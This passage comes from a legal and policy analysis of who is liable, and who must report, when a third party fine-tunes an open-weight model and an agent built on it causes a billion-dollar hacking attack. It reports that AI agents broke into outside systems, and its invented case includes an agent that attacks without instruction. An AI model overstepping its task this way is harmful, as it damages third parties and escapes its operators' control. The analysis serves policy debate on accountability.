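Victims would have to bring most of their claims under national law, which varies and usually requires them to prove fault. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to use the AI Act's duties as a guide to reasonable care. They also argue that a breach of the Act can itself support a claim in countries such as Germany. A failure to test the model before release could therefore help a victim's claim, but a late incident report usually couldn't have caused the loss.

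In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on Google's autocomplete feature, which had suggested defamatory search terms. It held that Google had to take reasonable steps to stop them once it knew of them. By analogy, the original developer of an AI model might have little responsibility for a version modified by someone else until it was told about that version, and might then have to warn people and ask hosts to take it down.

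Hacker and Holweg would divide liability by comparing the original model with the modified one. If the original doesn't produce the harmful output "with statistical significance", only the modifier is liable. If the original does, its provider is liable, and if both contribute, they are liable together. This is a sensible starting point and would make both A and B liable on the invented results. But statistical significance is the wrong cut-off because it depends partly on how many tests somebody runs. A harmful output that appears once in a thousand attempts could count only if enough tests were run. A court should give more weight to how often the original causes harm and how bad that harm is.

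### The American proposals of 2026

Congress discussed liability throughout the autumn of 2026, after agents from OpenAI and other companies broke into outside systems. None of the proposals has become law, and most seem to address cases where a company loses control of its own agent.

In September, senators were considering a duty of care that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A duty that only the government enforces wouldn't compensate anyone, but it could still affect A if reasonable steps included testing what happens when someone fine-tunes the model.

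Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy went further with a bill that would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* says the push covers the "makers and users" of advanced models. B's customer is plainly the operator or user. But A made the original model, B made the version that attacked, and the customer assembled the agent, so all three could arguably be called the maker. The definition of "maker" is especially important when liability is criminal, since it would be harsh to prosecute A over a model it had never seen.

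A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that it would clarify developers' liability when "their agents" cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue. Whether it would help these victims depends on whether an agent that a stranger built on an altered copy still counts as one of A's.

The SAFE AI Act raises the same difficulty. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the bill on 19 November. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), says the bill would include civil penalties and leave states free to adopt stronger rules, but doesn't mention private lawsuits or modified models. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026),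 the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would cover an attack nobody ordered much more clearly than one ordered by B's customer, in which the model did what its user intended, though not what A intended.

An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, deals with modification directly. It would apply product liability law to AI systems and let governments and private parties sue, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that deployers, the companies that put a system to use, could be liable for "unauthorized modifications or misuse", but could seek dismissal if the developer is available and solvent. A's licence permits fine-tuning, so B's modification may not be unauthorised. If the rule did cover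 B or its customer, that firm could seek dismissal on the ground that A was available and solvent. Dismissal makes some sense when a small firm uses a large company's product as supplied, but much less when the firm has altered it.

Illinois legislators considered the opposite approach. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect a developer from liability for critical harms if it hadn't caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety protocol and a transparency report. Critical harms include property damage of at least $1 billion, so A could be careless about how modifiers would use its weights and still owe nothing for damage on that scale. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

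More proposals are likely. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing bills that include company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

### Two model bills that cover modification in detail

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, offers the clearest legal language on modified models in its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill that a state could adopt. The bill would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, unless a third party's "substantial alteration" caused the harm. The developer would have to prove that the alteration occurred and that it caused the harm.

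The exception is very narrow because it doesn't cover routine fine-tuning or any modification that the developer knew or should have known its release would enable. A company that publishes weights knows that people will fine-tune them and remove safeguards, so A could hardly ever rely on the exception. The bill would in effect reverse *Robinson* for open-weight models, since Reed-Prentice won despite evidence that it could have foreseen the hole.

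A and B would probably both be manufacturers, because this bill counts anyone who develops or controls a sufficiently capable model as a frontier developer. A court deciding whether the model was defective would consider whether its safeguards were reasonably robust against removal by fine-tuning. It would also consider whether someone could monitor and halt the model, which A can't do with a downloaded copy.

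The Future of Life Institute's other bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would impose strict liability, meaning that a developer pays for the harm even if it was careful and its model had no defect. A developer that publishes weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any model derived from them within five years of release. Catastrophic harm includes more than $1 billion in property damage over a year, so $1.05 billion in destroyed data and equipment would be just over the threshold.

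This bill defines a frontier developer more strictly, as a company that has conducted a training run above 10^26 FLOP and develops or controls a frontier model. B hasn't conducted such a run, so it would be exempt, as would its customer. A would therefore owe the whole amount for an attack by a model that B altered and B's customer ran. The bill preserves claims against B and the customer under other laws, but A couldn't use the bill to make them contribute.

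### Arguments for and against strict liability

The traditional example of strict liability is a dangerous animal. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, explains that in many places the owner of a tiger must pay for anyone it hurts, however careful the owner was. The comparison works for a model on A's own servers, but less well for published weights, because A no longer controls the copy that B has trained further.

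The Future of Life Institute justifies strict liability on the grounds that reasonable care can't eliminate the risk of catastrophe and that a few companies profit from creating that risk. It also argues that victims shouldn't have to prove a defect in something they can't inspect. This argument is weaker for open weights, which anyone can test, though the developer still has private knowledge of the training data and earlier test results. A better argument for including open weights is that the original developer may be the only company in the chain with enough money to pay damages. Character.AI, whose product was at issue in *Garcia*, filed for bankruptcy in October, according to Kahn. It was much larger than many firms that fine-tune models.

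The main objection to strict liability is that the developer would pay for the harm but not receive all the benefits. Suppose there is a 1% chance over five years of a $1.2 billion claim over a modified copy. The developer's expected cost is $12 million, and it can't charge people who download the model for free. If the model is worth $50 million to them, publishing it is worthwhile for society but not for the developer. Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source development for roughly this reason, and could push AI companies into their customers' markets. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes more account of benefits to other people.

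Supporters could reply that nobody knows whether the chance is 1%. If it is 10%, the expected harm is $120 million, and publication should stop. If regulators can't estimate the risk, there is some case for holding the company that knows most about the model liable, so that it loses its own money if it underestimates the risk. But a company can't pay for harm larger than its assets, so it wouldn't bear the full loss from a large enough catastrophe.

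Liability can also discourage developers from looking for dangers. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious flaw in using lawsuits to govern AI, because the public depends heavily on developers to discover the risks. He concludes that government or independent experts need to check developers' work before anything goes wrong.

Strict liability might discourage testing somewhat less than negligence does. In a negligence case, an internal test showing that A ignored a danger can lose A the case. Under strict liability, A would pay compensation with or without that test, so it has less reason to avoid running it. Evidence about causation would still matter, since A would not be liable if its model had played no part in the harm. The Institute's strict-liability bill weakens this advantage for open weights by limiting liability to "reasonably foreseeable" harm, because a developer that had studied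 how people might misuse modified copies would find it harder to call the misuse unforeseeable.

The Institute's product bill partly counters the incentive not to look by requiring developers to keep records, including test results and logs of model behaviour, for at least six years. If a developer can't produce them, the court may assume they would have been unfavourable to the developer. That seems fair for A's own tests, but it would be unfair for logs of B's model, which A never had. The word "may" lets the judge decline to make the assumption in that case.

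### Applying the rules to A, B and the customer

B's customer is the most obvious defendant. If it ordered the attack, it is liable for deliberate wrongdoing and has probably committed crimes. If it gave the agent a legitimate task and the agent attacked without being told to, the customer may still have been negligent to leave the agent running unsupervised for 19 hours. But only B knows who the customer is, and the customer may have little money.

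B is in a weaker position than A. It trained the model on records that included security tests, sold access to the result and was the only company that could see who was using it. The victims would ask whether B tested its version for hacking skill and checked what its customer wanted it for. B can't rely on *Robinson* as a defense for a modification it made itself. It could argue that A should have warned it about the original model's results in simulated break-ins, but that argument would help little if A had published those results.

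A's liability depends on the legal theory. The remoteness argument from *Hamilton* could defeat the negligence claim. The modification defence looks weaker, because the original model could have carried out the attack. A's licence probably disclaims responsibility, but the victims never agreed to it. If B promised to cover A's losses, that promise protects A only to the extent that B can pay.

| Rule | A | B | B's customer |
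|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence in New York | Uncertain, because A may owe the victims no duty | A stronger claim, especially if B did no testing | Likely liable, and also for deliberate wrongdoing if it ordered the attack |
| Product liability in New York | Uncertain, because a free file may not be a product | Possibly liable for its own version | Unlikely, as it sold nothing |
| Revised EU directive | Probably not covered, as its model is too old | Covered only if its changes were substantial, and only for consumers' losses | Not covered unless it supplied the agent to others |
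| Institute's product bill | Liable if the model was defective | Same | Same |
| Institute's strict-liability bill | Liable without fault | Exempt | Exempt |

The shares a jury assigns may matter less than who can pay. For property damage, New York generally lets a victim collect the full award from any defendant responsible for it, and that defendant can then pursue the others for their shares. Suppose a jury awards $1.05 billion and assigns 70% of the responsibility to the customer, 25% to B and 5% to A, the share Hobart received. A's share would be $52.5 million, but if nobody can find the customer and B has only $20 million, the victims could collect the remaining $1.03 billion from A.

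## Whether modifiers and hosts should report too

In the invented case, Developer A took three weeks to learn that B existed. By then B had deleted the record of its customer's instructions to the agent. B probably broke no reporting law in New York or California, because only frontier developers have reporting duties there. A lawmaker who wants such facts in future cases could make A responsible for modified copies, put duties on B, involve the hosts between them, or rely on voluntary reports.

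### Keeping the original developer responsible

California nearly did this in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The bill defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 FLOP, at a cost of over $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Smaller changes would generally have produced a "derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to stop derivatives from causing critical harm.

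The reporting duty was narrower than the duty of care. A developer had 72 hours to report an incident affecting its covered model or any derivatives it controlled. A didn't control B's version, so SB 1047 probably wouldn't have required A to report this attack.

The bill also had a gap for cheap fine-tuning, which looks like a drafting mistake. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the June 2024 version counted any copy fine-tuned with up to 3×10^25 FLOP as a derivative. The final text counted such a copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. If 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million, B's 4×10^24 cost about $4 million, so B's version might not have been a derivative. A court might still have treated it as one, because derivatives also included copies combined with other software, and B's customer had added tools.

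Most critics objected to holding the original developer responsible for other people's conduct. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm the...*, Li (2024) argued that no developer can predict every use of its model. Representative Zoe Lofgren expected companies to stop releasing open models, according to Reason. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) compared the developer to the maker of a word processor, who can't promise that nobody will write a ransom note with it. The three organizations wanted each company's responsibility to depend on its ability to cause or reduce harm.

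Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that developers wouldn't be responsible for an open model once someone had effectively turned it into a different one, according to MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024). Mozilla and its co-signers had criticised the bill for requiring "reasonable assurance" of safety, and the legislature changed the requirement to reasonable care.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to the bill's thresholds. He thought smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the expensive ones, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

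The objections about prediction are much weaker against a duty on A to report, since A can describe an attack afterwards without having foreseen B's actions. The duty would place no direct burden on small modifiers. It would also be fairly hard for A to evade, although if responsibility passed to the modifier above a compute limit, A could shift it by having a friendly outside firm do a large fine-tune. But A knows only about its original model, so in the invented case this duty would produce the same report A filed on 4 March, with the same facts missing.

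### Putting duties on modifiers

B, the modifier, knows what it changed, so the obvious alternative is to have B report. Williams and colleagues list duties that a modifier could have, including registering with an authority, updating the model's documentation, testing the modified model, adding safeguards and reporting incidents. They would impose a duty only on modifiers likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level, and only where the duty would reduce that risk.

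The difficulty is picking out those modifiers. Williams and colleagues want a criterion that tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to game and doesn't catch too many people. None of their candidates does well on all four:

| Criterion | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Modifier's revenue or staff | Easy to measure | Says little about risk |
| Control of the weights | Finds people able to fix problems | Singles out open models |
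| Compute or data used | Easy to measure | Misses cheap removal of safeguards, and a modifier can stop just short |
| Type of training data | Finds some dangerous fine-tuning | Hard to separate weapons data from ordinary biology |
| Gain in capability | Tracks some risks well | Requires testing after the change |

Compute is an especially poor guide to capability. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most of the improvements studied raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

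They therefore suggest combining criteria in three questions:

1. Does the law already regulate the original model? If not, the modifier has no duties.
2. Did the modifier knowingly or intentionally make a significant change to its safeguards? If so, duties apply.
3. If not, does the modifier have other reasons to believe that the change could create unacceptable risks? Examples are a warning from the original developer, a large gain on dangerous tasks, or heavy use of compute.

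A modifier that meets the test would register, describe its changes and intended use, and show that it either hadn't raised the risk too much or had dealt with the increase.

B passes the first question, since A's model is regulated, and nothing suggests that B deliberately removed safeguards. The third question is harder because B would have known that its version completed 52 of 100 simulated break-ins, against the original's 30, only if it had tested. A firm that avoids testing has fewer reasons to believe that its changes made the model better at break-ins. A regulator could reduce this problem by treating the choice of training data as a reason in itself, which could apply to B because its data included security tests.

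If B had registered, the state could have identified it in early March and asked it to save the logs. The cost would be modest for a firm that had spent about $4 million on fine-tuning, but a hobbyist who had spent $50 could easily spend more on proving the model was safe than on making it. Someone planning an attack wouldn't register.

Williams and colleagues don't recommend imposing these duties yet. They would start with voluntary guidance and duties on original developers, then watch whether modified models cause enough harm to justify more. This is sensible, but governments can't count harms from modified models unless incident reports record the modification. At a minimum, reporting forms should include a question about modification now.

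### Testing what changed

Hacker and Holweg propose a test for EU law that keeps the Commission's one-third compute threshold and adds a review of the likely consequences. They call it compute and consequence scanning. Applied to B, it works as follows:

1. *Compare the compute.* If B used more than a third of A's training compute, it normally becomes a provider. This step doesn't apply if someone changes only the instructions or connects the model to a collection of documents.
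2. *Scan the consequences.* Whatever the compute, B considers who could be affected and how the modified model could fail. The method comes from engineering, where a team lists possible failures and rates each by its severity, its likelihood and how hard it would be to detect.
3. *Look for a major increase in risk.* If the scan finds one, B becomes a provider even below the compute threshold.
4. *Match the duties to the risk.* B has to report serious incidents only if the increase concerns systemic risk. Other significant risks lead to lighter duties, such as documentation.

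The scan can distinguish risky modifications from harmless ones when the amount of compute used can't. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would usually pass, while fine-tuning on a small amount of hate speech could make the modifier a provider. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive is normally harmless, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files may not be.

For B, the result probably depends on the security tests in its training data. A careful scan would ask whether they could make the model better at breaking into computers, and a large cyberattack could well be a systemic risk. The thresholds on their own give inconsistent answers:

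| Test | Compute threshold (FLOP) | B's 4×10^24 as a share of it | Is B covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, to become a developer | 3×10^25 | 13% | No |
| Commission's one third, if B can estimate A's compute | 6.7×10^25 | 6% | No |
| Williams and colleagues' example of 10% of the regulatory threshold, in New York | 10^25 | 40% | Not on compute alone |
| The same example in the EU | 10^24 | 400% | Probably |
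| Hacker and Holweg's combined test | 6.7×10^25, or a major increase in risk | 6% | Probably, because of the data |

The main weakness is that B predicts the change instead of measuring it, and has an interest in predicting that nothing will go wrong. Fine-tuning on harmless-looking data can weaken a model's safeguards, so a scan of the data may miss the risk. Hacker and Holweg considered treating every fine-tune as a substantial modification until thorough tests showed otherwise, but thought this too burdensome for small firms. A short comparison of the original and modified models on a fixed set of dangerous tasks would be a reasonable compromise.

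They would also let small firms use templates, and would create two lighter sets of duties for modifiers instead of imposing either full provider duties or none. Substantial modifiers would evaluate risks before release, while minor ones would keep a written analysis. An honest scan in B's files would have shown investigators in March what B had changed and what B expected. Investigators could have learned what the customer did only if B had also kept its logs.

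### What hosts could record and pass on

Hosts already have account records, upload dates and some download records. They may know how to reach a modifier, though they don't know why the modifier made a change.

Model hosts could adapt a rule from EU food law. Williams and colleagues describe the rule, which requires every business to know who supplied a product and who received it. Authorities can then trace a contaminated ingredient in both directions without any company knowing the whole chain. A model host could require each uploader to name the parent model, or state that there is none, and could save a digital fingerprint of the file. When someone reports an incident, the host would notify the original developer and the people who had downloaded or modified the model.

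Naming the parent model would take an uploader about a minute. The host would have more work to do. A host the size of Hugging Face couldn't check every claim by hand, but it could run automatic provenance tests on a sample. Uploaders could still lie about the parent model, share files privately or use BitTorrent.

Hacker and Holweg go further and propose a voluntary store of original models, so that investigators can check whether a modified model's fault is also in the original. New legislation could create a presumption that an original model was defective if its developer hadn't deposited it, which the developer could rebut with other evidence. They also want a voluntary register of modified models, and duties for hosts based on the EU's rules for online platforms, including a duty to provide ways to flag harm.

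An ancestry tag wouldn't have exposed B if B only sold access to its version and never uploaded it, but a forwarded notice might have. B's engineer didn't see the notice on A's page until 22 March, 12 days after B's logs began to disappear. B could have saved the logs if the download site had required an account and emailed A's notice to everyone who had downloaded the file. The site could have done this without giving A anyone's name.

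SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough compute to train a covered model, and to keep those records for seven years. B's run was probably too small to qualify. The customer's agent was even less likely to qualify, since running a model takes far less compute than training one.

### Relying on voluntary reports

Victims, researchers and B's own engineers could all report without a new legal duty, but it is often unclear where to send a report. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't know about existing channels. Of the 12 reporting systems they compared, only three allowed anonymous reports and eight coordinated with other organisations. The number of fields ranged from seven to 53.

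Longpre and colleagues designed their own reporting system, FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face. The reporter's answers to a few early questions determine which questions follow, and only six fields are required. The reporter can download the finished report or send it to several developers, security coordinators and incident databases at once.

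Sending one report to several recipients works well for modified models, because a victim may not know whether A, B or a host can help. In the invented case, a victim could have sent the log entry "a-large-2.1-ops7" to A and Hugging Face on 26 February, three days before the newspaper article. That would have helped only if the victim's lawyers had allowed the report and the recipients had acted on it.

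Under voluntary reporting, small modifiers take on only the work they choose, but anyone with something to hide can stay silent. After the veto, Senator Wiener said that nobody can enforce promises companies make voluntarily and that such promises seldom serve the public well, according to his office. He was talking about the large labs, but B would have the same incentives and get less public attention.

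### The case for leaving hobbyists and open-weight developers alone

Open models are useful, and the people who benefit most are often those least able to handle paperwork. Li points out that students and academic researchers depend on models they can open up and study. Mozilla and its co-signers add that regulators and civil society can test an open model without the developer's permission. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, almost double the 2023 figure, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. They concede that direct evidence on the economic value of advanced open models is limited.

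There is also little evidence of harm. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of concrete harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", though this may be partly because it is hard to prove what caused the harm. A reporting law would certainly burden many people in order to learn more about a kind of disaster that hasn't clearly happened.

If makers spent two hours on forms for each of the roughly 570,000 models on Hugging Face with a named parent model, the total would be about 1.1 million hours, or 600 working years. A rule limited to frontier models would cover far fewer, but many hobbyists would still have to find out whether it covered them. Large companies have lawyers to handle this, so the rule could push small competitors out of the market.

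Duties on modifiers and hosts could also make modification harder to see. Many hobbyists already share models in private groups, and a registration rule would give more of them a reason to do so. Attackers would ignore the register, so the regulator would spend its time on the honest people who filled it in. The duties could also discourage original developers from publishing weights, since withholding them is the surest way to avoid reports about other people's models.

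### The case for new duties

The people who know how the model was changed currently have no duty to tell anyone. That is hard to defend after a billion-dollar attack, particularly when the missing evidence may disappear within two weeks. It's also unfair to A, which has to report an event it can't explain, while B is allowed to stay silent despite knowing much of the explanation.

Early information is more valuable when a model's weights are open, because nobody can recall them once they are published. Özcan and colleagues warn that governments may not learn that a dangerous threshold has been passed until someone has misused a published model. Licences are a weak substitute for law here. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open models even though the licence prohibited it.

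Evidence of harm is also scarce partly because of the lack of reporting. Investigators who never ask whether a model was a modified copy won't find many cases. And unlike a hobbyist, a firm like B spent millions of dollars, sold access to the result and was the only company that could see its customer's activity.

Most of the arguments against new duties are objections to registration and testing before any incident. They are convincing for hobbyists, and the present evidence doesn't justify a general register. But they are much weaker against a duty to save records and answer questions after a major incident, which places almost no burden on a modifier unless someone uses its model, or a closely related one, in a disaster.

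### Two federal bills

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to Transformer. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would create a federal regulator without binding safety standards. Neither of those provisions assigns reporting duties to modifiers. Under the MONITOR Act, the government would examine A's original model before B modified it, and would examine B's version only if that counted as another advanced model. Neither bill would override stronger state laws, so New York could still act.

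### A draft clause for New York

The following clause would turn the sentence in Governor Hochul's memorandum into a rule:

> 1. A critical safety incident pertains to a frontier developer's frontier model even if an unaffiliated third party has changed the model's weights.
> 2. If the developer does not know who changed the weights, what they changed or what the change contributed to the incident, it shall say so in its report and list the inquiries it has made and plans to make. The developer may not claim ignorance of a fact that it could reasonably have learned before the report was due.
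> 3. The developer shall amend its report within 30 days of learning a missing fact.
> 4. After the developer files its report, the developer or the office may ask any company that distributes the model's weights or hosts versions of the model to send notice of the incident to each account holder the company knows to have downloaded or modified the model. The company shall send the notice within two days and need not identify the account holders to the developer.
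> 5. A person who receives the notice and has changed the model's weights shall keep existing records from the dates of the incident for 90 days. If the office asks in writing, that person shall state within ten days which model they started from, what they changed and who used the result.
> 6. This section does not require anyone to register or test a modified model. A statement made under this section is not an admission of fault.

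The clause keeps A responsible for the first report. It sets no compute limit because A may not know within 72 hours how much compute B used, and an unnecessary report is little burden. The existing test of material contribution still applies, so A wouldn't have to report an attack if its model contributed almost nothing to it.

The clause replaces "may describe" with "shall say so", and "as appropriate" with a duty of reasonable inquiry. It covers only changes to weights, so it leaves out distilled models and agents built on unmodified models. That is a real gap, but including every company that connects a model to software would make the rule's scope enormous.

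Modifiers and hosts have duties only after an incident. In the March timeline, A filed its report on the 4th at 16:00. If A had immediately asked the download site to send a notice, B would have heard by the 6th, four days before B's logs began to disappear. A popular model could have millions of downloaders, and most would ignore the notice, so the notice should give the name that appeared in the victim's logs.

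The New York office might be able to adopt the rules for developers on its own. The legislature would probably have to enact the duties for hosts and modifiers and decide on penalties for ignoring them. Even then, the notice wouldn't reach someone who got the weights from a friend, and New York would struggle to make a modifier in another country answer its questions.
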